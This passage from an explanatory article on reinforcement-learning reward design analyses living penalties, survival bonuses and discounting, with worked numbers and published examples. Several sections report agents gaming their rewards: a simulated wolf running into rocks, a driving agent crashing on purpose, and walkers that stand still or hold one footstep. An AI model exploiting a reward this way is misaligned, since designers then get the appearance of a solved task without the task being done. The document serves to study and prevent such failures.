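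There may therefore be no constant that selects the episode length the designer wants. Suppose the maze also has a middle goal, which takes 8 steps and gives a reward of 7. No constant makes it the best plan, even though its reward is larger than the near goal's and it takes fewer steps than the far goal. At c = −2/3, where the near and far goals both score 3.33, the middle goal scores only 1.67. At lower values of c the near goal scores higher than the middle one, and at higher values the far goal does, so the best length jumps from 4 steps to 10 as the designer reduces the penalty. The middle goal's reward would have to exceed 8.67 for any constant to select it.

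### Waiting for ever when rewards are discounted

With discounting, waiting for ever earns only a finite total, so a large enough final reward can compete with it. Suppose that the agent is one step from a goal that pays g and ends the episode, and that all other rewards are zero before the designer adds c. Finishing now pays g + c, because the last step also earns the constant. Waiting for ever pays c/(1 − γ). Waiting is better when

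c/(1 − γ) > g + c

cγ/(1 − γ) > g

c > g(1 − γ)/γ

Raising γ lowers the per-step bonus at which finishing the episode stops being worthwhile. For g = 10, this threshold is about 1.11 at γ = 0.9, 0.10 at γ = 0.99 and 0.01 at γ = 0.999.

The distance to the goal does not affect this threshold. If the goal is k steps away, the final reward has a discounted value of γᵏ⁻¹g. By finishing, the agent gives up all rewards of c after step k, which have a discounted value of cγᵏ/(1 − γ). Dividing both by γᵏ⁻¹ gives the same comparison as before.

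The agent also gains nothing by waiting for a while and then finishing. Delaying by one step yields c immediately plus γ(g + c) afterwards, which totals more than g + c exactly when c is above the same threshold. If one step of delay is worthwhile, so is the next, and the agent never has a reason to finish. Below the threshold, every delay reduces its return.

The formula also applies to penalties. Suppose the only exit carries a penalty of p and every step carries a penalty of d, so that g = −p and c = −d. Leaving at once is then better than staying forever when d > p(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.99, a per-step penalty of just over 0.10 is enough to make taking an exit with a penalty of 10 better than staying forever.

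### Russell and Norvig's grid world

Unlike in the four-plan example, the agent in Russell and Norvig's grid world can't choose exactly how its episode ends, because its moves sometimes go wrong. A shorter route can therefore also be riskier. *Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter from the third edition of their textbook on artificial intelligence, describes a grid with four columns and three rows. The agent starts in the bottom left corner, (1,1), with the column given first. The top right corner, (4,3), is an exit with a reward of +1, and the square just below it, (4,2), is an exit with a reward of −1. An obstacle fills (2,2). A move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent bumps into a wall, it stays where it is.

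Every step also has a reward r, and there is no discounting. At r = −0.04, an agent that reaches the good exit after 10 steps has a return of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The best policy at this value of r is cautious. From (3,1), the agent turns left and takes the long way round instead of going straight up past the bad exit.

The chapter describes the best policy for four ranges of r. Below −1.6284, the agent heads for the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. Between −0.4278 and −0.0850, it takes the shortest route to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad one. Between −0.0221 and 0, it avoids that risk entirely. If r is positive, it avoids both exits.

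The chapter leaves six other policies as an exercise. Solving its equations for every value of r gives all ten. In this solution, two of the switching points are −1.6497 and −0.4526, whereas the chapter gives −1.6284 and −0.4278.

| Reward per step | What the best policy does, going down the table | Expected steps from the start | Chance of the good exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6497 | Steps from (3,2) into the bad exit | 5.0 | 11% |
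| −1.6497 to −1.5643 | Goes up from (3,2), but still heads for the bad exit from (3,1) | 5.1 | 21% |
| −1.5643 to −0.7311 | Goes up from (3,1), past the bad exit | 5.9 | 81% |
| −0.7311 to −0.4526 | Leaves the start by going up instead of right | 6.3 | 96% |
| −0.4526 to −0.0850 | Goes left from (4,1) instead of into the bad exit | 6.4 | 97% |
| −0.0850 to −0.0448 | Turns back at (2,1) to take the long way round | 6.7 | 99% |
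| −0.0448 to −0.0274 | Turns back at (3,1) as well | 6.7 | 99% |
| −0.0274 to −0.0221 | Pushes against the obstacle at (3,2), so that it cannot slip into the bad exit | 7.7 | 100% |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Pushes against the bottom edge at (4,1) for the same reason | 7.7 | 100% |
| Above 0 | Avoids both exits | No end | 0% |

As r rises, the expected length never falls. It stays the same between two neighbouring rows when the policies differ only in a square that the agent cannot reach from the start. The biggest improvement comes at r = −1.5643, where the chance of reaching the good exit rises from 21% to 81%. The expected return from the exits rises by 1.21, while the expected length rises by only 0.77 steps. Dividing 1.21 by 0.77 gives about 1.56, the per-step penalty at which the two policies tie.

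The last two rows show that even a small bonus can keep the agent from ever finishing this task, which has no time limit. At r = −0.01 the agent always reaches the good exit, in 7.7 steps on average, while at r = 0.01 it never leaves. According to the chapter, when r is positive the agent only has to choose carefully in the three squares next to the exits. Every action is optimal elsewhere because the total reward is infinite whichever one the agent takes.

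The best policy is the same whether or not the designer also penalizes the final step. Hahsler's *MDP* solves the same grid in code with a reward of −0.04 for every step except the one into an exit. The value of every non-terminal square is 0.04 higher than in the chapter, with the start at 0.745 instead of 0.705. Every policy that eventually ends avoids exactly one penalty, so the ranking of these policies does not change.

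### When a penalty is the right price of time

A designer who adds a penalty accepts a lower original return in exchange for shorter episodes. This makes sense if time has value that the original rewards omit. In two common situations, that value can be calculated exactly.

In one of them, the designer wants the highest return from episodes that last no more than L steps on average. The right penalty is then a Lagrange multiplier, which is a price that takes the place of a limit. Call it λ, so that c = −λ. Suppose that a policy with expected return G and expected length exactly L has the best score at this price. Any other policy that respects the limit has a return G′ and a length T′ ≤ L, and its score is no better:

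G′ − λT′ ≤ G − λL

G′ ≤ G − λ(L − T′) ≤ G

No policy within the limit therefore has a higher original return.

In the four-plan example with a limit of 4 steps, the near goal is the best plan, and any penalty between 2/3 and 4 selects it. With a limit of 10 or more, the far goal is within the limit, so the right penalty is zero. With a limit of 7, the best the agent can do is choose each goal half the time, at random, which averages 7 steps and a return of 8. The matching penalty is 2/3, but the two goals tie at that value, so the penalty alone does not determine how often the agent should choose each.

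The multiplier also measures how much the best return would rise if the limit were one step higher. Between limits of 4 and 10 steps, each extra step raises the best return by 2/3, because the agent can replace some visits to the near goal with visits to the far one. Between 1 and 4 steps, each extra step raises it by 4. These values apply to a limit on the average length, so an occasional episode can still last much longer.

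Episode length also matters if the agent starts a new episode as soon as the last one ends and the designer cares about reward per step over many episodes. Quitting yields −6 per step, the near goal 6/4 = 1.5, the far goal 10/10 = 1, and waiting 0, so the near goal is best.

*Maximizing the Rate of Return* proves that the right charge per step in this situation is the best achievable rate. At a charge of 1.5 per step, quitting scores −7.5, the near goal 0, the far goal −5 and waiting −150. The charge is right because the best score is exactly zero. If no plan scores above zero, then G ≤ λT for every plan, so none earns more than λ per step, and the plan that scores zero earns exactly λ. The chapter calls this charge the "shadow" cost of time and compares it to the saying that time is money.

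The designer does not need to know the best rate in advance. The chapter gives a method that starts with a guess at the rate, finds the best plan when each step is charged that amount, and uses that plan's rate as the next guess. At a charge of 0, the best plan is to go to the far goal, which earns 1 per step. At a charge of 1, the best plan is to go to the near goal, which scores 2 after the charge and earns 1.5 per step before it. At a charge of 1.5, the near goal is still best and scores zero, so the search ends with 1.5 as the best rate.

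When returns and lengths vary by chance, the rate is the expected return divided by the expected length, not the average of the rates in individual episodes. Suppose half of all episodes give a reward of 2 in a single step, and the other half give no reward in 9 steps. The average of the two rates is 1, but over many episodes the agent receives 2 for every 10 steps, or 0.2 per step. With discounting, the chapter similarly divides the expected discounted reward by the expected discounted time.

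A delay between episodes changes the right price. In the chapter's example, a builder receives one offer per period for a house and can build another after selling it. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be 100 or 200, building costs 80, and nothing else costs money. If building takes no time, accepting the first offer earns 70 per period on average, while waiting for 200 earns 120 every two periods, or 60 per period. If building takes two periods, accepting the first offer earns 70 every three periods, or about 23 per period, while waiting for 200 earns 120 every four periods, or 30 per period. By the chapter's rule, the builder should accept any offer that covers the building cost plus the value of the building time, which here is 80 + 2 × 30 = 140.

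In the maze, a pause of 10 steps after every episode would have a similar effect. The near goal would earn 6/14, or about 0.43 per step, and the far goal would earn 10/20, or 0.5 per step. The right penalty would fall from 1.5 to 0.5 per step, and with that penalty the far goal would be best. The penalty is useful when the algorithm maximizes the total reward of each episode rather than the reward per step.

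### When the best policy has to end the episode

Some policies never end the episode. When Hahsler drew a policy for the grid at random, none of its 1,000 simulated runs from the start reached an exit, because the policy keeps the agent moving around four squares on the left side of the grid. Each run scored −4 because the simulation stopped after 100 steps. Without that cut-off, the penalties would have added up without limit.

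In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1991) give conditions under which such a policy cannot be optimal. A stochastic shortest path problem is the task of reaching a destination at the lowest expected total cost when moves may have random results. In an early version, which they credit to Eaton and Zadeh, the task was to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time, so every step had a cost. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also allow steps with negative costs, which are positive rewards in reinforcement learning.

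They consider stationary policies, which make the same choice every time the agent is in the same state. They call such a policy proper if it reaches the terminal state with probability 1 from every starting state, and improper otherwise. In terms of rewards, they assume the usual loop of zero rewards after the end, at least one proper policy, and a return of minus infinity from at least one starting state for every improper policy. They also need a technical condition on the available actions, which holds if each state has finitely many actions.

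Under these conditions an optimal stationary policy exists, and every such policy is proper. A proper policy has a finite return from every state, so the best return is never minus infinity, and an improper policy falls short of the best return in at least one state. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis also show that the Bellman equation has only one solution that gives the terminal state a value of zero, and that applying the equation repeatedly converges to it from any starting values.

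When moves are deterministic, the condition on improper policies means that every loop that avoids the end must have a negative total reward. If the agent can collect a reward of 1 each time it goes round a 5-step loop, it averages 0.2 per step, so the living penalty must be more than 0.2. In general, the penalty must exceed the highest average reward per step that the agent could earn by never finishing. In Russell and Norvig's grid, this average is zero before the designer adds r, so any negative r is enough.

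When the per-step reward is zero, the Bellman equation can have false solutions. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis describe two states between which the agent can move for free, with an exit from one of them that pays 1. Leaving is optimal, and both states are worth 1. But the equation also holds if both states have a value of 5, because each leads to the other at no cost. An algorithm could settle on those values and send the agent back and forth forever. If every step instead costs 0.01, the exit is worth 0.99 and each round trip loses 0.02, so the false solutions disappear. If every step pays 0.01, the equation has no finite solution.

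Without discounting, a reward for finishing therefore cannot fully replace a per-step penalty. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis note that in stopping problems where waiting has zero cost, one can encourage stopping by adding the same reward (a negative cost) to every way of stopping. Never stopping is then worse than stopping, but its total cost is still zero instead of infinity, so the guarantees no longer hold. In *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, Bertsekas and Yu (2013) study tasks with loops whose cost is zero or negative and find that an improper policy may even be optimal.

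The conditions guarantee that the best policy ends the episode, but not that it ends in a good terminal state. They hold in Russell and Norvig's grid at r = −2, where an agent following the best policy leaves by the bad exit 89% of the time.

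## Living penalties: hurrying, taking risks and giving up

A living penalty favours the shorter of two routes to the same goal and discourages going round in circles. Designers often want this, especially when an agent has learned to waste steps.

*CaPtain* (2026) describes such a case. Its robot agents act by writing code, and each request an agent sends can contain several movement commands. Early in training, agents averaged 0.69 movement commands per request when they succeeded and 0.78 when they failed. Later, these averages were 1.05 and 1.39. A cap on the number of requests did not prevent this, because the agent could pack more movements into each request. The designers therefore added a small penalty for each action. A penalty per request would have failed for the same reason as the cap.

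The same project had trouble with robots that completed a task but never declared it finished. In an earlier run, this happened in about 20% of episodes per round. The designers responded by adding a penalty of 0.008 for each physical action and 0.005 for each request, applied only after the task was complete and capped at a total of 0.45. An agent that hasn't completed the task therefore has no penalty to escape by failing early, and completing it remains worthwhile if the reward for success is more than 0.45. An ordinary living penalty applies from the first step, so an agent can escape it by ending the episode in any way, including by failing.

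### Faster routes that carry more risk

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a wide path or by a narrow ledge. The ledge saves n steps on average but adds a probability q of falling. Reaching the goal pays G, a fall costs F, and each step costs d. Without discounting, the ledge is better when

dn > q(G + F)

The left side is the value of the time saved. The right side is the expected loss from falling, which includes the goal reward that the robot no longer collects. Suppose G and F are both 10, the ledge saves 20 steps and the added risk is 5%. The right side is then 1, so the robot should take the ledge whenever the step penalty is above 0.05. If the step penalty is 0.1, the designer can make the wide path better by raising the penalty for falling above 30 or by lowering the step penalty below 0.05. Russell and Norvig's agent makes the same tradeoff when it takes the short route past the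 bad exit.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, object to this kind of time pressure when training four-legged robots. If the reward penalizes a robot's distance from its target at every moment, the best solution is to get there as fast as possible, which they say leads to "needlessly aggressive and dangerous motions". The penalty also discourages slowing down before an obstacle or walking around it. Designers can add penalties for speed and force, but they then have to tune them for each case.

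Their alternative sets a deadline by giving the task reward only during the last second of an episode, which lasts up to six seconds. The reward depends on how close the robot is to the target, so arriving after two seconds earns no more than arriving after four. They compared this with a continuous version that gives the same reward throughout the episode. The deadline version climbed stairs with steps up to 0.4 metres high at a 95% success rate, compared with 0.2 metres for the continuous version. At the same success rate, it crossed gaps up to 1.2 metres wide, compared with 0.65 metres. The continuous version never reached 95% success on a course where the robot had to walk around obstacles.

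This comparison supports the case against constant hurry, but it doesn't measure the effect of a living penalty, because the continuous reward was positive and varied with distance, whereas a living penalty is the same everywhere. A deadline also suits only tasks where the designer knows how much time is reasonable.

*Resilient Legged Local Navigation* (2023) gives the task reward near the end of the episode and separately penalizes falls and collisions. To encourage early arrival, it also applies a constant penalty at every step until the robot is close to its target. Because this penalty stops near the target, a robot that has arrived has no reason to end the episode. A robot that is still far away could benefit from ending it to avoid the remaining per-step penalties, unless the penalty for falling and the lost task reward together outweigh them.

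### Worse endings that are closer

An agent may also give up on the goal and take a poorer ending nearby if the penalty for the extra steps to the goal outweighs the extra reward there. The per-step penalty needed for this follows from the same thresholds as in the four-plan maze. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) warns that, in tasks with several endings, excessive penalties can lead the agent to take the shortest way out without completing the task.

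For a software agent, the quickest way to end an episode is often to give up. *Bench2Robust* (2026) trains agents to use software tools and recover when something goes wrong. A completed task earns a reward of 1 if it takes 12 steps or fewer. Each further step lowers the reward by 0.02, down to a minimum of 0.3 at 47 steps. A failed task earns 0.3 times the share of the required actions that the agent got right.

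Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to complete a task. Under this scheme, it earns the floor of 0.3. Without the floor, losing 0.02 for every step after the twelfth would leave it with 1 − 1.76 = −0.76, so it would do better to give up at the start and earn 0. With the floor, a slow success never earns less than a failure.

Because of the floor, the agent has no reason to hurry after step 47. The designers deal with one form of waste separately, by reducing the whole reward to zero if the agent makes the same call four or more times. Their approach also needs a success reward to reduce, so it doesn't directly apply to tasks in which an agent should keep going, such as driving or walking.

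### Failing on purpose

Some endings are failures that the designer has penalized, but not heavily enough. If failing costs F and the agent would otherwise pay d on each of m further steps without reaching a goal, then without discounting it does better to fail when

dm > F

*Reward Redesign*, a developer's notes on a driving project, describes an agent that learned to crash early because continuing to drive was penalized far more than crashing. The agent controlled a car on a ring road in SUMO, a traffic simulator. Its reward combined penalties for the traffic's speed errors, the car's own spacing error and control effort, so it was never above zero. The reward averaged about −0.5 per step, or −2,500 over an episode of 5,000 steps. A collision ended the episode and added a penalty of 1, so crashing at step 100 avoided 4,900 more steps and about 2,450 in penalties.

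The agent could do this only after the developer switched off collision avoidance in the simulator, SUMO. With it on, SUMO overrode 99.1% of the agent's commands, and the agent kept accelerating and left the braking to the simulator.

Better driving could in principle have made crashing unattractive. Without discounting, though, driving for the whole episode beats an immediate crash only if the average penalty is below about 1/5,000, or 0.0002, per step, and the penalty the developer reports is 2,500 times larger.

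The obvious remedy is a larger collision penalty. With a step penalty of −0.5, it would have to be about 2,500 to deter a crash at the start of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, a little under 50 would be enough, because step penalties far in the future count for little. The developer rejects this remedy, arguing that no fixed collision penalty is robust because the size needed depends on the length of the episode and the scale of the rewards. That is a good reason to revisit the collision penalty when either changes, but a large enough one does work if the designer knows the longest possible episode and the worst likely step penalty.

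The developer instead proposed to replace the total penalty J, measured before the project's usual division by 100, with the reward

r = (J_max − J)/J_max

where J_max is the worst possible penalty, 875.9 in an example with four cars. The reward now lies between 0 and 1, and a collision gives 0. A step that used to give −0.5 now gives about 0.94, so a crash at step 100 forfeits about 4,600 in future reward.

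This change multiplies every reward by a positive number and adds a constant of 1 per step. The constant removes the incentive to crash, since the multiplication doesn't affect that incentive. Perfect driving now earns only 0.06 more per step than the driving that used to average −0.5, which may be a weak signal to learn from. The developer reports that a safety method that had failed under the old reward worked after the redesign, but this comes from one person's project log, not a controlled comparison.

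### Agents that have not yet learned the task

A penalty that is safe for a skilled agent can still ruin the training of an unskilled one, because learning depends on the return the agent can get with its present skill. At the start of training, the agent usually takes many steps and seldom reaches the goal.

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, which takes 50 steps. If it tries but fails, the episode runs to a time limit of 200 steps. The agent can also fail deliberately in 5 steps, for a penalty of 5. The table shows the undiscounted expected returns.

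| Chance of reaching the goal | Keep trying, charge of 0.1 | Fail on purpose, charge of 0.1 | Keep trying, charge of 0.02 | Fail on purpose, charge of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.75 | −5.5 | −3.35 | −5.1 |
| 30% | −12.5 | −5.5 | −0.1 | −5.1 |
| 60% | −5 | −5.5 | 3.8 | −5.1 |
| 90% | 2.5 | −5.5 | 7.7 | −5.1 |

With a penalty of 0.1 per step, trying to reach the goal is better only if the agent succeeds more than 58% of the time. Below that level, the agent does better by failing. If it fails every time, it gets no more practice at reaching the goal and can remain stuck, even though a skilled agent would get a far higher return. With a penalty of 0.02, trying is better even for an agent that never succeeds, because the penalties over 200 steps total only 4.

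A widely shared story from China seems to fit this pattern. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a simulation in which a wolf earned 10 for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. They had learned to run into a rock, which killed them and so stopped the time penalty. Many people on Chinese social media saw their own burnout in the wolf.

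The sizes of the penalties make the behaviour plausible. Hitting a nearby rock loses the wolf about as much reward as ten seconds of unsuccessful chasing. For chasing to be better, the wolf needs roughly a 10% chance of a catch if the chase would last 20 seconds, and roughly 50% if it would last 60. Hitting the rock was therefore the better choice only while the wolf was bad at catching sheep. One of the designers, who goes by Sdust, blamed the small number of training iterations, and with more training the wolf eventually learned to catch sheep.

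ChinAI reported the story second-hand, from an article in the Chinese outlet Xinzhiyuan that drew on the designer's own account. The story includes specific reward values that are consistent with the result, but no catch rates or comparison with other penalties. It is a good illustration of the behavior but weak evidence of how often it happens.

A smaller per-second penalty would have kept the wolf from giving up early in training. At 0.01 per second, an unsuccessful chase would have to last 100 seconds before its penalty matched the one for hitting the rock. But saving ten seconds would then be worth only 0.1, so a skilled wolf would have less reason to be quick. One solution is to add the penalty later in training. *CaPtain* introduced action penalties once the agent was already completing some tasks and had started to waste movements.

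Few controlled tests vary only the step penalty. The closest comparison comes from Wang, who studied agents that learn by imitating an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates how expert-like each action is, and a formula turns that estimate into a reward. One formula always gives positive rewards and another always gives negative ones. The table shows normalized returns, where values near 1 indicate successful imitation.

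| Simulated task | Can the episode end early? | Always-positive reward | Always-negative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Yes | 1.101 | 0.014 |
| BipedalWalker | Yes | 0.966 | 0.020 |
| Hopper | Yes | 1.007 | −0.004 |
| Walker2d | Yes | 1.069 | −0.001 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 1.101 | 1.104 |
| Reacher | No | 0.913 | 0.887 |

The negative reward failed in all four tasks where the episode could end early and worked about as well as the positive one in the other two. This is consistent with the agents ending episodes early to escape further penalties. However, the two formulas differ in shape as well as sign, so the constant may not explain the whole difference in performance.

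A third formula, whose rewards can be positive or negative, also failed in Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. Its reward is negative whenever the discriminator assigns a higher probability to an action being the agent's than the expert's. That is probably true of most actions at the start of training, so an untrained agent would receive something close to a constant penalty.

### Walking robots and clipped rewards

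Rewards for walking robots often contain many penalties, which can add up to an unintended living penalty. The reward in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) is the sum of nine terms. Two reward the robot for matching its commanded speed and rate of turning, with a combined maximum of 1.5 before scaling by the length of a time step. Most of the others penalize things like vertical motion, jerky commands and high joint torques. An episode ends early if the robot's body touches the ground, but none of the nine terms penalizes the fall itself.

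Early in training, a robot's reward can easily be negative. If the robot is 1 metre per second off the commanded speed, the main tracking term falls from 1 to about 0.02. Bouncing at a vertical speed of 0.6 metres per second subtracts 1.44. The term for long strides also turns negative when a foot spends less than half a second in the air. A robot that moves this badly would get a higher return by falling over at once. The 2021 paper reports no such failure, and its robots learned to walk on rough terrain in under 20 minutes of training.

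However, LeggedGym-Ex, a framework built on the team's published code, legged_gym, has a safeguard called only_positive_rewards, which is on by default. On each step, the program adds up all the reward terms and replaces a negative total with zero, as LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* shows. The worst possible step then gives 0, the same as the time after the episode ends, so falling can never be better than carrying on.

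Clipping is more convenient than a failure penalty because it doesn't require knowing the episode length. But it discards information, since a slightly bad step and a terrible one both give 0. It can also change which behaviour is best. Suppose one gait gives 0.5 on every step, while another alternates between 2 and −2. Over two steps, the steady gait earns 1 and the uneven one earns 0. After clipping, the steady gait still earns 1, but the uneven one earns 2. In a maze, clipping would remove the living penalty, which is there to make the agent hurry.

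The method is still in use. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), the four-legged Go1 robot's reward has a floor of zero on each step, and the main experiments add no penalty for falling. A robot that falls therefore loses only the reward it would have earned later.

*CaT* (2024) uses the same loss to enforce safety limits. It is motivated by the concern that rewards with a dozen terms are laborious to tune and don't guarantee that a robot respects every limit. Breaking a limit therefore brings a chance of losing all future reward. This deters the robot only if its future rewards are positive on balance, because losing a negative total would benefit it.

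Other designers keep negative rewards but add a large penalty for falling. Modulabs' *H1 RewardsCfg 설정* reproduces the Isaac Lab simulator's settings for the H1 humanoid robot, which give a fall a weight of −200 and tracking the commanded speed a weight of 1. A single fall therefore cancels 200 steps of perfect speed tracking. The settings also turn off the penalty for vertical motion, so the robot has less to escape by falling. Such a large weight may make a robot too cautious, so that it avoids useful movements because it sometimes falls while learning them.

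### Penalties that the agent can postpone

With discounting, a failure penalty also gives the agent a reason to delay failure. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 counts as about 13 if it comes 200 steps from now and less than 1 if it comes 500 steps from now. With no other rewards, an agent would therefore prefer a penalty of 100 in 200 steps to a penalty of 20 now.

An agent that can't reach any goal faces the same threshold as one whose only exit carries a penalty. It should delay failure as long as possible if the per-step penalty is below the threshold, and fail immediately if it is above. The threshold is proportional to the failure penalty, so a designer who raises the failure penalty to prevent deliberate failure also raises the per-step penalty needed to prevent stalling. That may be fine for a robot that should stay upright, but not for one that should report that it is stuck.

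The same incentive applies to ordinary penalties, as Rudin and colleagues found with their six-second episodes. Their robot was penalized for effort and impacts, and more so when it walked than when it stood still. The task reward came at a fixed time, so the robot gained by delaying its effort, and it learned to wait until the last moment and then run to the target. With γ = 0.99 and 50 steps per second, the settings in the team's 2021 paper, a penalty five seconds away has about 8% of the weight of an immediate one.

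They fixed this with a penalty of 1 for every step in which the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. The robot can avoid this penalty by walking, so it has much less incentive to fall over than under a constant living penalty.

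## Survival bonuses: standing still and refusing to finish

A designer can also discourage falling by rewarding the robot for every time step it stays up. Simulated walkers often receive such a survival bonus because a fall ends the episode, and a robot that can't yet walk gets little other reward. Suppose the robot falls after 20 time steps in one early attempt and after 60 in another, making almost no forward progress in either. If only forward movement is rewarded, both attempts score about zero, so the reward doesn't favor the second. With a bonus of 1 per time step, they score about 20 and 60, so the robot can learn to balance before it learns to walk.

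Once a robot has learned to balance, it can collect the whole survival bonus by standing still. If the task ends on success, the robot loses the bonus for the remaining steps when it succeeds.

### The bonus in four standard tasks

Gymnasium, the library with the pole-balancing task, also contains several simulated walkers. Hopper has one leg and Walker2d has two, and both move only in a vertical plane. Ant has four legs, and Humanoid is a two-legged figure with arms. The Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages give the reward for each step as

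reward = bonus + w × forward speed − control cost − contact cost

Speed is in metres per second. The control cost is a weight times the sum of the squared joint torques, and the contact cost, which only Ant and Humanoid have, does the same for outside forces on the body. The current default values are:

| Task | Bonus | Speed weight w | Control weight | Contact weight | Torso height that counts as upright |
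|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | Above 0.7 m |
| Walker2d | 1 | 1 | 0.001 | none | 0.8 to 2.0 m |
| Ant | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.2 to 1.0 m |
| Humanoid | 5 | 1.25 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 | 1.0 to 2.0 m |

Hopper and Walker2d must also keep their torsos within a certain angle of the vertical. An episode ends when the robot leaves the permitted range or after 1,000 steps, whichever comes first. Before version 5 of these tasks, the robot received the bonus even on the step in which it fell.

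Standing still for a whole episode therefore earns about 1,000 in Hopper, Walker2d and Ant and about 5,000 in Humanoid, minus small penalties. The first three have to travel at 1 metre per second to earn as much from movement as from the bonus. Humanoid has to travel at 4 metres per second, a running pace for a person.

Ant shows why some bonus may be necessary. It has eight joints, with torques between −1 and 1. If it picks torques uniformly at random, the average control cost is 0.5 × 8 × 1/3, or about 1.33 per step. Without the bonus, an untrained Ant that goes nowhere would lose that much per step on average and would do better to end the episode. With the bonus it still loses about 0.33 per step, but it can earn up to 1 per step by keeping its torques small. In Hopper the control cost can't exceed 0.003 per step, so the bonus has little to offset.

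### How standing still becomes a resting point

*Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) reports high scores on older versions of these four tasks. Comparing a motionless robot's return with the best of these scores gives an idea of how much of the attainable return it can collect.

| Task | Standing still | Best score of Mania and colleagues | Share earned by standing |
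|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,000 | 3,909 | 26% |
| Walker2d | 1,000 | 11,389 | 9% |
| Ant | 1,000 | 5,146 | 19% |
| Humanoid | 5,000 | 11,600 | 43% |

Even in Humanoid, standing still earns less than half of what a good runner earns, but it earns most of what a slow walker does. Walking at 0.8 metres per second adds a forward reward of 1 per step to the survival bonus, so a full episode earns 6,000 before penalties. Standing still earns five sixths of that.

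A policy that is still learning to walk also falls, so the table below shows how long a Humanoid walking at 0.8 metres per second must stay up to score more than it would by standing still for 1,000 steps, ignoring control and contact costs.

| Bonus per step | Return from standing still | Steps the walk has to last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,000 | 834 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 501 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 91 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

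With the default bonus, a robot that walks briefly and falls at step 50 earns 300, while one that stands still earns 5,000. Without the bonus, they earn 50 and zero. If the bonus is large, a learning algorithm that improves a policy by small changes will therefore tend to reject the first clumsy attempts at walking, since nearly all of them lead to falls. Standing still is then a local optimum, meaning that every small change lowers the score, although a very different policy would score much higher.

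The bonus also makes Humanoid scores hard to interpret. Mania and colleagues note that earlier researchers considered the task learned at thresholds of 2,500 and 5,280. A robot that never moves easily passes 2,500 and nearly reaches 5,280, and it can get slightly closer by falling forward at the very end. Mania and colleagues instead used a threshold of 6,000, as an earlier group had.

### Random search without the bonus

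Mania and colleagues encountered this local optimum. Their algorithm starts with a policy that applies no torque. For each of many random changes to the policy's parameters, it runs one episode with the change and one with its opposite. It then shifts the parameters towards the changes that scored better. The policies are deterministic, so they always choose the same action in the same state.

With the default rewards, the search found policies that made the robots stand still for a thousand steps. Mania and colleagues suspect that the task designers added the survival bonus to help stochastic policies, which choose actions partly at random. A stochastic policy has more trouble keeping the robot upright, but it keeps the robot moving whether or not movement increases the reward, so it can discover how to step forward by accident. A deterministic policy that has learned to stand can keep the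 robot standing still.

They therefore subtracted the bonus from the rewards in Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid during training, and put it back when evaluating the policies so that their scores were comparable with other people's. Scores on Humanoid reached 6,000 after an average of 142,600 episodes across three random seeds (different starting points for the program's random numbers). In a larger test with 100 seeds, training succeeded about 70% of the time on every task except Walker2d, where the rate was about 20%.

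These scores show that a walker can learn without a survival bonus, at least with this algorithm. They don't show how much removing the bonus helped, because the main results include no comparable scores with it. Removing the bonus also wasn't enough for Humanoid, which the algorithm could learn only after rescaling the measurements of the robot's state.

The method may work partly because it starts with no torque. Control costs are then zero, so the robot has little to gain from falling early. Without the bonus, an Ant that began with large random torques would incur control costs that act as a living penalty. Once a robot moves forward, it has a reason to stay up even without a bonus, since a fall ends its forward reward.

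### One long footstep

The 2019 Learn to Move competition raised the same problem with a more elaborate reward. Participants had to make a simulated human body with 22 muscles walk at commanded speeds and in commanded directions. On the GitHub page for the simulation software, osim-rl, the participant luckeciano warned in a discussion titled *Is this reward function good for competition evaluation?* that a controller could score well without walking.

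The positive rewards came from a bonus for staying alive and from the duration of footsteps. An agent could therefore collect them by stepping on the spot, or by beginning one footstep and holding it until the episode ended. In one of luckeciano's tests, an agent that made a single footstep earned 47 and lost only about 10 for muscle effort and for missing the target velocity.

luckeciano's original complaint also claimed that the target velocity at the starting position was zero, so an agent standing there would lose nothing by staying put. luckeciano later withdrew this claim. There was a penalty, but it was too small to matter much. luckeciano then suggested changing at least the weights, because otherwise some of the top entries might not walk.

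Bliznashki (2019), in *NeurIPS Learn to Move Competition*, describes a second-round reward with bonuses for being alive, taking new steps, and staying near a target for long enough, and penalties for effort and velocity errors. A new step required the left and right feet to alternate contact with the ground, so holding one footstep did not count as a new step. The target moved after two to four seconds, and the agent then had to walk to the next one.

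On the leaderboard in AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2019*, the first three entries scored 1,490, 1,347 and 1,304, the fourth scored 285, and the sixth scored 103. The reward for reaching targets probably accounts for much of the gap between third and fourth. Bliznashki, who finished sixth, never got his agent to stop and stay at a target. The competition still gave an alive bonus, but it was too small for an agent to win by collecting it and ignoring the targets.

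### A constant bonus against a learned reward

A comparison by Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* suggests that constant bonuses can still be useful. They gave an agent a second network that adds its own reward to the task's reward on every step, and trained this network so that the agent's learning would raise its score on the original task. One of several baselines was an agent that received a constant "live bonus" instead.

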